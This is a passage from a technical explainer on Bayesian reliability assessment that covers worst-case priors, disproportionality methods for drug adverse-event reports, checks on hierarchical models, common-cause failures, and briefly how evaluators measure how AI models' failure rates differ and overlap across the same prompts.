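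|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | Counts slightly against it |
| Zero | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Cannot count against it |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Nearly rules it out |
| Certain to fail | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | One clean scenario rules it out |

Winter driving helps by making the third situation improbable. The main threat to the claim is then the second situation, in which the vehicle is perfect in winter and slightly too unreliable in summer. No amount of winter driving can exclude it, because the assessor left a 10% chance that summer is worse and did not say how much worse.

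Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that the gain levels off, while Salako and colleagues found that it eventually reverses in their models. With the prior in the table and 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the confidence peaks at about 86% after 2,200 failure-free winter scenarios and falls to 76% after 10,000. A perfect vehicle is more likely to produce a winter record that long than a vehicle that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and in this prior the vehicle that is perfect in winter does not meet the claim in summer. An assessor who finds this absurd probably holds a further belief, such as a limit on how much worse summer could be, and should add it to the list.

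### When a peer has failed

All these bounds based on peer systems assume that the peers have not failed, so none of them applies as it stands once a peer has failed. Zhao and colleagues define a general model that allows earlier products to fail, but their theorems cover only products that have not. Salako and colleagues and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that neither the peer nor the target has failed.

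An assessor with a full prior can easily account for the failure. Suppose the assessor's belief about the share of fault-free products is a Beta(9, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and carries as much weight as observing ten earlier products. If one peer is found to be faulty, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 2), and the expected share falls to 9/11, or about 82%. Nine further peers known to be fault-free would bring it back to 90%, although in practice a long record without failures can only suggest that a product has no faults.

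The worst case reacts far more strongly. Under the beliefs in Zhao and colleagues' numerical case, a single peer's failure in its test raises the greatest possible doubt about the process from 5% to more than 99.9%. This happens because the stated beliefs allow for a good process whose products never fail the test, and one failure would rule out such a process. To avoid this, the assessor would also have to state that even good processes sometimes produce a product that fails.

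Published theorems cover failures of the target itself and show the same behaviour. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, bound the probability that software will handle a given number of future demands after some failures and many successes. If the assessor states only one point on the prior, such as 80% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, a single failure reduces the bound to zero, however many successes there are. This happens because the whole 80% could be assigned to a failure probability of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. The bound stays above zero if the assessor also states how likely the failure probability is to be below some much smaller value, such as 1 in a million.

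With that second point, confidence in the software can recover after a failure, but slowly. Salako and Muhammad compared a flat prior with the worst of all priors that agree with it at two points. To show a 99% chance of handling 46 more demands, the flat prior requires 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 if one of them fails. The worst prior requires 39,000 to 47,000 demands without a failure, depending on the points chosen, or 52,000 to 63,000 if one fails.

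### Whether worst-case priors are too implausible to use

The method prevents confidence that comes only from the shape of a prior. A beta distribution assigns a probability to every range of failure probabilities, including ranges the assessor has never considered, and the tenfold difference in required testing shows how much those assignments can matter. If the worst case meets the requirement, a regulator who accepts the stated beliefs has no reason to dispute the rest of the prior.

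The protection doesn't extend to the statistical model or the data. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a driving monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Under one set of beliefs, an assessor who knows which type of failure occurred loses all confidence after a single failure and never regains it, while an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can regain confidence after enough further failure-free operation. Here the less detailed data give the more optimistic answer, even though both assessors use the worst case.

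The main objection to the method is that nobody believes the priors it uses. No engineer thinks that a vehicle's failure probability must be one of two or three exact values, one of them just above the limit. The worst prior also depends on the claim and the test results, so an assessor cannot know it before the tests. Salako and Muhammad call these priors "degenerate" in their 2025 paper, but reply that the assessor believes only the stated constraints, not the priors. The worst prior shows which unfavourable conclusions those constraints allow.

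This is a good answer if the question is whether the evidence is strong enough to put a system into service. It is less convincing for an owner who needs a realistic failure probability, for instance to decide whether replacing a generator is worth the cost. The worst case may be far from that probability, and the gap can be extreme after a peer fails. In the illustration, a peer's failure lowered the expected share of fault-free products by eight percentage points but raised the worst-case doubt to near certainty, which would lead an owner who acted on it to scrap good systems.

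The bound is still useful alongside a full prior because it shows which belief the conclusion depends on. Zhao and colleagues imagine a nuclear plant's operator negotiating with its regulator over fifty clean products. When the two differ moderately in their doubts and almost agree on the upper limit for R, the operator's remaining doubt is 0.05% and the regulator's is 0.12%. If the regulator thinks R could be as high as 9.8%, the regulator's doubt rises to 11%. They would then do best to look for evidence on how often the company's faulty products pass their tests.

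## Using incident reports that lack a count of exposure

Analysts often have a count of failures but no record of exposure. For example, a manufacturer may receive trouble reports from operators without knowing how many of its generators are still in service or how often operators start them. The gamma-Poisson model for known running time can't use such reports directly.

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. Doctors and patients can report harm they suspect a medicine caused, and regulators collect these reports in spontaneous-report databases. The FDA had more than seven million drug reports by spring 2014. Each report names one or more drugs and one or more reactions. The databases contain no count of patients who took a drug without harm or whose harm went unreported.

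### Expected counts from the database's own totals

Analysts get around the missing exposure by comparing a drug's reports with all the other reports in the database. If drugs and reactions were unrelated, the number of reports naming both a given drug and a given reaction would be about

E = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the reaction) / all reports

*Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives the example of the antifungal drug itraconazole. If seizures make up 1% of all diagnoses and itraconazole has 800 diagnoses in total, its expected number of seizures is eight. If the observed count O is 24, the observed-to-expected ratio O/E is 3.

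This ratio describes the mix of a drug's reports, so it can mislead anyone who reads it as a risk. Suppose two drugs each have 800 reports, 24 of them for seizures, but one has a million users and the other 50,000. Their seizure ratios are the same, although the second drug has twenty times as many reported seizures per user. If a drug tripled the frequency of every reaction, its total number of reports would triple, and so would its expected counts, leaving all its ratios unchanged.

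The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other drugs' reports, which leaves the drug's own reports out of the comparison group. The PRR is close to the observed-to-expected ratio unless the drug accounts for a large share of the reaction's reports. Suppose a database of a million reports has 100 reports of a rare reaction, and half of them name a drug with 1,000 reports in total. The observed-to-expected ratio is then 500, and the PRR is about 1,000.

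Age and sex can also create a spurious association, for instance if older people both take a drug more often and have more heart attacks. Analysts can reduce this problem by calculating expected counts within groups of similar patients and adding them up. Canida and Ihrie (2017), in *openEBGM*, did this by sex for reports on dietary supplements. For one supplement and raised heart rate, which had a single report, the expected count fell from 0.036 to 0.029, so the ratio of observed to expected reports rose from 28 to 35.

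### Why small counts mislead

A ratio of 35 from one report is weak evidence, but such ratios are common. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) describes tables with millions of cells, most with a count of 0 or 1. In Canida and Ihrie's data, a vitamin product and a heart function test appeared together in a single report. The expected count was about 0.0003, so the ratio was 3,356.

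Requiring several reports helps but doesn't solve the problem. About one in 870 pairs with an expected count of 0.2 will have three or more reports by chance. A database with a million such pairs would contain over a thousand of these, each with a ratio of at least 15.

The information component, or IC, shrinks the ratio towards 1 by adding a half to both counts:

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means the drug and the reaction appear together as often as expected, and each unit increase doubles the shrunken ratio. Three reports against 0.2 expected have a raw ratio of 15, but the shrunken ratio is 3.5/0.7, or 5, which gives an IC of 2.32. With 300 reports against 20 expected, the raw ratio is again 15, the shrunken ratio is 14.7, and the IC is 3.87.

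Norén and colleagues (2013) proposed this kind of shrinkage for any observed-to-expected ratio in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*. It is equivalent to using a gamma prior with both parameters equal to 0.5 and the expected count, E, in place of running time. The weight on the raw ratio is E/(E + 0.5), which is 29% for an expected count of 0.2 and 98% for 20. Unlike the priors for generators and pumps, this one is fixed in advance, so the same observed and expected counts always give the same IC.

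Gauffin (2025), in *Disproportionality Functions for Pharmacovigilance*, gives the lower limit that goes with it:

IC₀₂₅ = log₂(2.5% quantile of a gamma distribution with shape O + 0.5 and rate E + 0.5)

For three reports against an expected 0.2, the quantile is 1.21 and the lower limit is 0.27. For 300 against an expected 20, the quantile is 13.0 and the limit is 3.71. Analysts usually call a pair a signal if this limit is above zero. With two reports the limit is never above zero, and with three it is above zero only if the expected count is below about 0.34. According to Gauffin's manual, the count has to exceed three, but the manual's formula gives a positive limit for the three reports here.

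Some researchers use an approximation instead of the gamma quantile. The version in Wang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, is

IC₀₂₅ ≈ IC − 3.3(O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

It gives 0.25 and 3.68 for the two pairs, close to the exact values.

### The Uppsala neural network

The IC comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which manages the World Health Organization's international database of drug reports. In 1998 the database held nearly two million reports, and about 35,000 more arrived every quarter, too many for the panel of experts who looked for new reactions. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and colleagues, 1998) describes a system built to choose which drug-reaction pairs the panel should examine.

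The network is a simple one by current standards. Each drug and each reaction is a node, and the strength of the link between two nodes is

IC = log₂[P(drug and reaction)/(P(drug) × P(reaction))]

The three probabilities are the chances that a report names the drug, that it names the reaction, and that it names both. If an analyst estimated them by raw fractions, the expression in brackets would be O/E. The network instead gives each probability a beta prior, chosen so that the link starts near zero, and updates it with the reports. The posterior gives both an estimate of the IC and a lower limit for it. Ahmed and Poncet document this version in *BCPNN*, along with a 2006 revision that models the probabilities jointly and calculates the result by simulation. Adding a half to each count is a simpler way to get a similar kind of shrinkage.

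Bate and colleagues ran the network on past data to see when it would have detected known reactions. It detected the link between the blood-pressure drug captopril and coughing at an early stage. It did not flag the heart drug digoxin for acne or rash, although many reports list digoxin with these reactions because all three are common.

They also tried the network on one quarterly update. It flagged 1,004 pairs, of which 307 involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of those concerned new drugs. Twelve of the 53 were missing from two standard reference works and a newsletter on drug reactions. A panel could manage that workload, but a pair's absence from the reference works shows only that it is new, not that the drug causes the reaction.

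The centre has used the method routinely since 1998. *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007) lists two links that the method found before they were established: one between the epilepsy drug topiramate and glaucoma, and one between SSRI antidepressants taken by mothers and withdrawal symptoms in their newborns.

### The gamma-Poisson shrinker

DuMouchel's method estimates the prior from the database itself. Each pair has a true ratio λ, and its count follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. The prior for λ has two parts, as Canida and Ihrie set out:

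λ ~ P × Gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − P) × Gamma(α₂, β₂)

One part can describe the many pairs with ordinary ratios, and the other can describe the few with very high ratios. A single gamma distribution fitted to both would shrink real associations too much or coincidences too little. The analyst estimates the five hyperparameters from the whole table by empirical Bayes. Canida and Ihrie advise trying several starting points for the search, because it can stop at a poor solution.

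Each pair's counts then update both gamma distributions and their weights, as in a robust mixture prior. The method summarizes the posterior by its geometric mean (EBGM) and 5th percentile (EB05). A common rule counts a pair as a signal if EB05 is at least 2, which means the model gives at least a 95% probability that reports are at least twice as frequent as expected.

The table compares the two methods. For illustration, the prior puts a weight of one third on Gamma(0.2, 0.1), which has a mean of 2 and a long tail, and two thirds on Gamma(2, 4), which has a mean of 0.5. All entries are ratios, so the IC's limit counts as a signal when it is above 1.

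| Reports and expected count | Raw ratio | IC as a ratio | Its lower limit | EBGM | EB05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0.0003 | 3,356 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 against 0.2 | 15 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 2.05 |
| 30 against 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 300 against 20 | 15 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.5 |

Neither method flags the single report with the enormous ratio. Thirty reports against an expected 20 barely qualify as a signal under the IC rule and fall far short under the EB05 rule. The IC rule flags any excess that chance is unlikely to explain, while the EB05 rule requires at least a doubling.

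A prior fitted to real reports can shrink small counts much more than this one does. In a plot of its own data, the FDA found that pairs with two reports needed a raw ratio of about 10,000 to reach an EBGM above 5. Pairs with 10 reports needed a ratio of about 100, and pairs with 20 reports needed about 10.

### Borrowing across related reactions and drugs

The shrinker treats all pairs in the table as exchangeable, although a doctor would not. If a drug appears to cause hepatitis, reports of jaundice with the same drug deserve more attention, because both can indicate liver damage.

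Berry and Berry (2004), in *Accounting for Multiplicities in Assessing Drug Safety*, built this idea into a model with three levels: single reactions, the body systems they belong to, and all body systems together. For each reaction, the drug may change the log-odds by an amount θ:

log-odds with the drug = log-odds without it + θ

θ = 0 with probability π, and otherwise θ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The probability π that the drug has no effect on a reaction and the average effect μ can differ between body systems, but their values for all body systems come from shared distributions. Several raised reactions in one body system make a low π more probable there, which strengthens the evidence that the drug affects each of those reactions. They change the estimates for other body systems less.

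A simplified version, in which a drug either harms the liver or does not, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the chance that it does is 10%. Each liver reaction has a 50% chance of being more frequent if the drug harms the liver, and a 2% chance if it does not. Suppose also that the data on hepatitis are five times as probable if the drug raises its frequency as if it does not. On those data alone, the chance of a real increase in hepatitis is 27%. Equally strong evidence of an increase in jaundice raises it to 43%. If there are instead data on three other liver reactions, each about 3.3 times as probable if there is no increase in that reaction as if there is, the chance falls to 15%.

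Berry and Berry wrote their model for clinical trials, where researchers know how many patients received each treatment. An analyst can apply the model's three levels to spontaneous reports by using the expected count instead of the number of patients, but the result is then a ratio of reports and has the limits of such a ratio.

The same structure can group drugs by class, but this is riskier. Doctors had used propylthiouracil and methimazole interchangeably for over 60 years to treat overactive thyroids in children. The FDA's analysis of patients aged 17 or younger found strong signals of severe liver injury for propylthiouracil and none for methimazole. A model built on the assumption that the two drugs were alike would have pulled their estimates together, especially when there were few reports.

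A tree-based scan statistic also groups related reactions, but it does not shrink their estimates. It arranges reactions in a tree, from single diagnoses up to broad categories, and searches each branch for an excess. It then simulates data with no association to see how often chance alone produces an excess as large as the largest one in the tree. This method can find a problem spread thinly over several related diagnoses. However, it gives a test result for the branch, while a hierarchical model gives an estimate for each reaction.

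### Sensitivity, false alarms and delay

Shrinkage reduces false alarms but can also miss real reactions. Canida and Ihrie cite a 2006 comparison by Almenoff and colleagues, in which the PRR found more true positives than DuMouchel's model but also more false positives. In Wang and colleagues' study of heart problems with cancer drugs, the IC rule flagged 109, 102 and 59 reactions in three treatment groups, while a rule based on the reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the PRR, flagged 120, 109 and 70. Those counts don't show how many of the additional reactions were real.

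The calculations below illustrate the trade-off. The first three columns of figures are for a pair with an expected count of 0.5. The last is for a drug whose expected count grows by 0.1 a month and whose true ratio is 5, so one report arrives every two months. The EB05 rule uses the illustrative prior above.

| Rule for a signal | Reports needed | Chance of a signal with no association | Chance of a signal if the true ratio is 5 | Months until the signal |
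|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRR at least 2, chi-square at least 4, three or more reports | 3 | 1.4% | 46% | 6 |
| Lower limit of the IC above 0 | 4 | 0.18% | 24% | 8 |
| EB05 at least 2 | 5 | 0.02% | 11% | 16 |

Among 100,000 unrelated pairs of this kind, the PRR rule would raise about 1,440 false alarms, the IC rule 175 and the EB05 rule 17. The EB05 rule would also take ten months longer than the PRR rule to detect a reaction that is really five times as frequent as expected. Much of the difference comes from the thresholds. If the EB05 rule required a lower limit of only 1, it would need four reports, as many as the IC rule.

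The right balance depends on how the work of checking a false alarm compares with the harm from a delay. A reviewer can dismiss a coincidence in an afternoon, while a ten-month delay may injure many patients, so a sensitive rule makes sense for severe reactions as long as reviewers can keep up.

Detection can be delayed even without shrinkage if nobody searches the reports systematically. Sprint Fidelis leads, which connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart, could fracture and cause unnecessary shocks. The FDA noticed the problem by traditional methods in January 2007. A later analysis found that data mining could have detected it ten months earlier, in March 2006. Such an analysis overstates the method's performance because the analysts already know which product to look at.

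### When publicity prompts the reports

News of a suspected reaction leads doctors and patients to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. This is called stimulated reporting, and shrinkage gives almost no protection against it.

Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports in a database of a million, and 10,000 of all reports are for heart attacks. The expected number of heart attack reports for the drug is 10, and the observed number is also 10. A newspaper then suggests that the drug causes heart attacks, and readers report 40 old cases. The count rises to 50, against an expected 10.4. The shrunken ratio is now 4.6, with a lower limit of 3.4. This is a clear signal by any of the rules, although no patient's risk has changed. Shrinkage doesn't remove the signal because it corrects for chance in small counts, and 50 is too large for it to have much effect.

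Publicity can also hide a real reaction. Suppose the same drug has 20 reports of kidney failure against an expected 5. If a campaign about heart attacks brings in another 1,000 reports, the drug's total doubles, and so does the expected count for kidney failure, to 10. The ratio of actual to expected reports then falls from 4 to 2, even though patients have kidney failure as often as before.

The most useful check is to look at when each event happened and when it was reported. If the excess already appears in reports filed before the news, publicity can't have caused it. If it appears only afterwards, and mostly in reports of events from years earlier, stimulated reporting is the more likely explanation. An analyst can also exclude the heart-attack reports and recalculate the kidney-failure ratio, which restores the original expected count.

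Reporting also varies without publicity. New drugs tend to attract more reports in their first years, a pattern known as the Weber effect. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* suggests that this is probably why disproportionality analyses work well for drugs that have been on the market for less than five years. Reports about machines are likely to show a similar pattern. After a well-known breakdown, other sites will inspect their generators and report hesitant starts that they used to ignore, so the group's record will get worse even if the machines have not.

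### What agencies use

The FDA's most detailed public account of its methods dates from 2014, when its centres for drugs, for vaccines and other biological products, and for food all used the gamma-Poisson shrinker routinely. Data mining for medical devices was still under development. FDA staff also maintain public software for the method, which had reached version 0.10.0 in the CRAN archive. The IC remains the preferred measure in Uppsala. The January 2025 software that Gauffin describes, which is maintained from the centre's address, sorts its results by the IC and also offers the PRR and the reporting odds ratio. Software shows which methods the agencies' staff support, but not the thresholds that reviewers apply in 2026.

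Academic researchers often run several methods together. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* calls a signal highly credible if it passes four rules, two with shrinkage and two without. Passing all four is weaker evidence than it seems because they use the same reports. If publicity has inflated the count, all four will give the same wrong answer.

### From a signal to a failure probability

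A high ratio is a reason to investigate. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre describes its signals as suspected causes of harm that usually need further evaluation. Reviewers check whether the reaction is already known, then read the individual reports for the timing of the reaction and other possible causes.

Further investigation can support or weaken a link suggested by incident reports. Reports of liver damage with the weight-loss supplement Hydroxycut were unusually frequent, and patients' records showed that the timing was consistent with the supplement causing the damage and that most patients had no other apparent cause. The maker recalled the product in May 2009. Reports also linked cholesterol-lowering statins with the nerve disease ALS, but clinical trials, where researchers knew how many people had taken the drugs, did not show an excess of ALS cases.

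Turning a signal into a probability requires a measure of exposure. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gets one from insurance records, which show who received a drug and for how long. The gamma-Poisson shrinker needs only one change to work with these records, which is to calculate the expected count from the time patients spent on the drug. The shrinker's ratio is then a ratio of rates of harm, and multiplying it by the usual rate gives an estimate of the drug's rate.

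A generator maker could do the same with sales records. Suppose it has 24 reports of fuel leaks in one model, where 8 were expected, and finds that 3,000 of these machines were in service for two years. The reported leaks come to 0.4% per machine per year. If every report is genuine, this figure is a minimum, because some operators will have fixed leaks without reporting them. An owner who wants to use it in a hierarchical model needs to know what share of leaks operators report, and should include the uncertainty about that share in the model.

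## Checking the model and recognising its failures

A hierarchical model gives wrong answers if its assumptions don't fit the systems, even when the counts of failures and exposure are sound. The example for the checks is an owner whose generator has no record yet. Ten similar generators have made 200 starts each. One failed 4 times, and the others never failed. The owner uses the logit-normal model, expects a typical generator to fail on 0.1% of starts (with σ = 1.5), and gives τ a half-normal prior with a scale of 1.0.

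### Simulating fleets from the prior

Before fitting the model, the analyst draws hyperparameters from their priors, draws ten generators from the resulting population and simulates their starts. After a few hundred repetitions, an engineer can judge whether the simulated fleets are plausible. In the example, about 6% of the simulated fleets have a typical generator that fails on more than 1% of starts, and most engineers would accept that proportion.

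A bad result is usually obvious. If the analyst had tried to be neutral by giving μ a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the typical generator would fail on more than 99% of its starts in about a third of the simulated fleets.

### Comparing the worst system with simulated worst systems

After fitting the model, the analyst simulates new data from it and checks how often the worst simulated system is at least as bad as the worst real one. If this almost never happens, the population distribution doesn't account for a system that bad.

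The result of a check depends on what the analyst simulates. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, used deaths after open-heart surgery on children under one year old in 12 English hospitals. The Bristol Royal Infirmary had the highest death rate, and its results had led to a public inquiry. In the usual posterior predictive check, the worst simulated hospital did at least as badly as Bristol in 23% of simulations, so nothing seemed wrong. But that check simulates new patients for the same 12 hospitals, and Bristol's deaths had already raised its estimated death rate. When they removed the information in the highest death rate before simulating, the figure fell to 0%, to the nearest percent.

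Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, replied that the usual check can work if the analyst keeps the hyperparameters and simulates new hospitals. A close approximation to this method gave 0.03 for Bristol. Gelman also prefers graphs to a single probability, because a misfit can be real but too small to matter. In one election analysis, 12.6% of seats changed party, while the model's 95% interval ran from 13.0% to 14.3%. The model was wrong by about one percentage point, which had no practical importance.

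### Predicting each system from the others

Another way to avoid using a system's data twice is to fit the model to the other systems and then predict that system's record. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, developed a version that compares two estimates of each system's failure probability, one from the other systems and one from its own data. Bayarri and Castellanos applied this check to the hospital data and got 0.00 for Bristol and 0.17 for the next most doubtful hospital.

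For the ten generators, the records of the nine with no failures imply about a 0.15% chance that a tenth generator would fail 4 or more times in 200 starts. Checking ten generators gives ten chances of a surprising result, so Marshall and Spiegelhalter suggest multiplying small probabilities by the number of checks. The result here is 1.5%, which is still low enough to take seriously. The owner should find out whether the generator that failed differs from the others, and can refit the model with a robust mixture, but should not drop the generator from the group because of this result alone.

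Refitting a complex model once for every system can take a long time. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) describes diagnostics for outliers and for conflict between prior and data that need only the simulation output from a single fit.

### Results across priors for τ

The analyst then repeats the whole analysis with other priors for τ. Suppose the owner will inspect the target if its chance of failing on the next start is 0.5% or more.

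| Half-normal prior for τ | Target's chance of failure on the next start | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Scale 0.5 | 0.19% | Leave it |
| Scale 1.0 | 0.30% | Leave it |
| Scale 2.0 | 0.8% | Inspect it |

The result is bad if the decision changes between rows, as it does in this table. The widest prior allows for generators that fail on a large share of their starts, and ten peers are too few to rule out that the target is one of them.

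### How the population distribution changes the upper tail

The shape of the population distribution can matter as much as its spread. In *Identifying influential model choices in Bayesian hierarchical models*, Scheel, Green and Rougier warn that analysts often choose a distribution's tails for convenience, although the results may depend strongly on them.

Kelly and Atwood show how large the effect can be with failure rates of digital control equipment, which varied so much between sources that many of the intervals did not overlap:

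| Population distribution | Median rate | Mean rate | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Lognormal, narrow hyperpriors | 0.007 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Lognormal, wide hyperpriors | 0.007 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

The 95th percentile hardly changes, but the mean rises twelvefold from the first row to the last. With the wide hyperpriors, more than half of the mean comes from the highest 5% of possible rates, which the data barely constrain. The gamma distribution has the opposite problem, because the probability it puts close to zero makes the mean too low.

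Kelly and Atwood consider the median more representative when sources vary this much. But an owner who wants to know how many failures to expect needs the mean, and so should report both the median and the mean under each distribution.

Checks on the data will rarely show which distribution is right. Bayarri and Castellanos simulated groups whose true averages followed a lognormal distribution and fitted a model that assumed a normal one. At the 5% level, their best check detected the mistake in 22% of data sets with five groups and 42% with ten, while the usual posterior predictive check detected it in none.

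### A bad system pulled towards a good average

A model can pass these checks and still give a misleading estimate for an unusual system. Suppose the typical generator in a family fails on 1% of starts and τ is 0.5, but one generator fails on 10%. After 5 failures in 50 starts, its estimated failure probability is only 3.5%. Even after 50 failures in 500 starts, the estimate is 8.4%. Shrinkage therefore lowers the estimate for a bad system most when its record is short, which is when the owner most needs a warning.

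The remedy is to judge the raw record instead of the shrunken estimate. Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, compare the gap between a provider's raw result and the group mean with the standard deviation expected for a new member of the group:

z = (y − μ)/√(s² + τ²)

For the bad generator, z is 3.5, and an ordinary member of the family would produce a value that high about once in 4,000 times. But if the bad generator's own record had helped raise the estimate of τ to 1, z would be only 2.2, and an ordinary member would produce a value that high about 1.5% of the time. Jones and Spiegelhalter therefore recommend estimating τ by a method that a few divergent providers can't distort.

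They also criticise the common practice of flagging any provider that is very probably worse than average. About half of all providers are worse than average, and a large one will have enough data to show this even if the difference is trivial.

### Failures with a shared cause

The models so far assume that systems fail independently once their failure probabilities are known. For example, *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker, 2021) assumes this for all units, within and across its subpopulations.

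Suppose three generators in the sound-or-flawed family fail in the same week. If the failures were independent, they would multiply the odds of a design flaw by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. But if all three had received the same contaminated fuel, which would stop a sound generator as easily as a flawed one, their failures are no evidence about the design. The analyst should count them as one event and consider whether the target could also receive such fuel.

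Failures that cluster by date, site or supplier are a sign that the model may be wrong. To check for clustering by date, the analyst can simulate failure dates from the model and compare the number of simulated days on which several systems failed with the number of such days in the logbooks.

Shared causes matter even more to an owner who relies on several systems at once. If two backup generators each fail on 2% of starts and their failures are independent, both will fail together on 0.04% of starts. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that stops both, they will fail together on 0.23% of starts, nearly six times as often. The owner could not detect this difference from estimates of each generator's failure probability alone, even if those estimates were accurate.

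Engineers often use the alpha-factor model for common-cause failures. It estimates what share of failure events stop exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) discusses a system with four redundant components and 36 failure events. One component failed in 35 of the events, and two failed in the other. The estimated share of events that stop all four components is 0.1% with a prior based on an analyst's expectations and 2.5% with a uniform prior. Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat alarming" and propose reporting the highest and lowest results from a set of priors.

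### Trends that look like spread

A model without a time term treats changes over the years as differences between systems. Suppose three groups of records come from successive five-year periods, with failure probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%. The model treats them as three systems, estimates a median of 2% and a τ of about 0.7, and predicts that a new system will be near that median. If the rise comes from ageing or declining maintenance and continues, the failure probability in the next period will be nearer 8%.

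Chiam and colleagues simulated a milder trend in clinical trials. The response rate without the new drug rose from about 14% in the earliest of eight past trials to about 20% in the new one. With a robust mixture prior built from all eight past trials, an ineffective drug appeared to work in 4.0% of simulations, compared with 2.6% without the trend. The mixture reduced the weight of the old trials too little to correct for such a gradual change.

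To detect a trend, the analyst can plot each system's raw result minus the model's prediction for it against the date of the system's records. If the points rise or fall over time, the model needs time as a covariate.

### An analysis that began because a peer failed

Owners often start an analysis because they have heard of a failure, so the first record they obtain is the failed system's. In the example, that record alone gives a raw failure rate of 4 in 200, or 2%. Adding the nine records with no failures brings the group's rate to 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%.

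The hierarchical model does not correct the omission. Given only the failed generator's record, it estimates the target's chance of failure on the next start at 1.4%, 1.6% or 2.5% under the three priors for τ, instead of 0.19%, 0.30% or 0.8%. All three estimates are wrong, but the sensitivity table would look reassuringly consistent because they are all well above the owner's limit of 0.5%. Chiam and colleagues point out that methods that adjust the amount of borrowing cannot recover studies left out at the start.

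To correct this, the analyst defines the group by a rule that ignores the outcomes, such as every generator of this model that the maker sold in a given period, and collects all their records, including those of the failed generator.

Sometimes the owner can't get the other records but knows how many generators there are. The model can then use the probability of the news that actually arrived. In the sound-or-flawed family, the owner of one generator would hear of a failure if any of ten peers failed during the year. The probability of that is

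1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

or 9.6% for a sound design and 89% for a flawed one. The news is therefore about 9 times as probable under a flawed design, not 20 times.

| What the owner takes into account | Probability that the design is flawed | Target's failure chance in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| One peer failed, as if it were the only one | 69% | 14.1% |
| At least one of ten peers failed | 51% | 10.7% |
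| One of ten failed and nine did not | 25% | 5.7% |

The middle row corrects for how the owner heard about the failure, and the last row shows how much the missing records would add. The number of peers must include every system whose failure the owner would have heard about. Publicity can also distort the count by prompting reports of old failures, as it does with drugs.

### What a report must contain

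Another person can judge the analysis only if the report lets them repeat it and disagree with particular steps. For the ten generators, it would need the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| The group | The rule for membership, every system considered, each exclusion and its reason, and which failures the owner knew of when choosing |
| Data | Failures and starts for all ten generators, the definition of a failure, and the dates |
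| Priors | The distributions for μ and τ, where they came from, and when the owner fixed them |
| Code | The program, the software version, and evidence that it works |
| Sensitivity table | The estimate and the decision under each prior for τ, under another population distribution, and with each peer left out in turn |
| Reversal | The observation that would change the decision |

The first row follows Chiam and colleagues, who advise trial planners to disclose every candidate study as well as the ones they used. *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, by Cook, Gelman and Rubin, describes a test for the code. The analyst draws true values from the prior, simulates data from them, fits the model and records where each true value falls in its posterior distribution. If the program is correct, then over many repetitions 10% of the true values fall in the lowest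 tenth of the posterior, 10% in the next tenth, and so on.

The easiest step to forget is stating what would reverse the conclusion. With the main prior, the target generator has a 0.30% chance of failing on its next start, so the owner leaves it alone. If one of the nine failure-free peers had also failed 4 times in its 200 starts, the target's chance of failing would be about 0.6%, and the owner would inspect the target.

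## What is measured about how AI models' failures vary and coincide

No two generators ever make the same start, but an evaluator can give the same prompt to any number of AI models. Evaluators can therefore measure how much the models' failure rates differ, which is the between-system spread τ, and also whether the models fail on the same prompts. These are separate quantities, as three invented pairs of models show. Each model answers the same 1,000 prompts:

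| Failures of model A | Failures of model B | Prompts on which both fail | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10% and 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 10% and 10% |
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 1% and 20% |

A hierarchical model of failure counts gives the same estimates for the two pairs with 100 failures each, because it uses only each model's number of failures and exposure. In the last pair, A fails only where B also fails, but B's failure rate is a poor estimate of A's. To update an estimate after a peer's failure, an owner therefore needs τ and a prior for the group's average, not the overlap between their failures.

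One formula contains both quantities:

log-odds that model i fails on prompt j = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + dᵢⱼ

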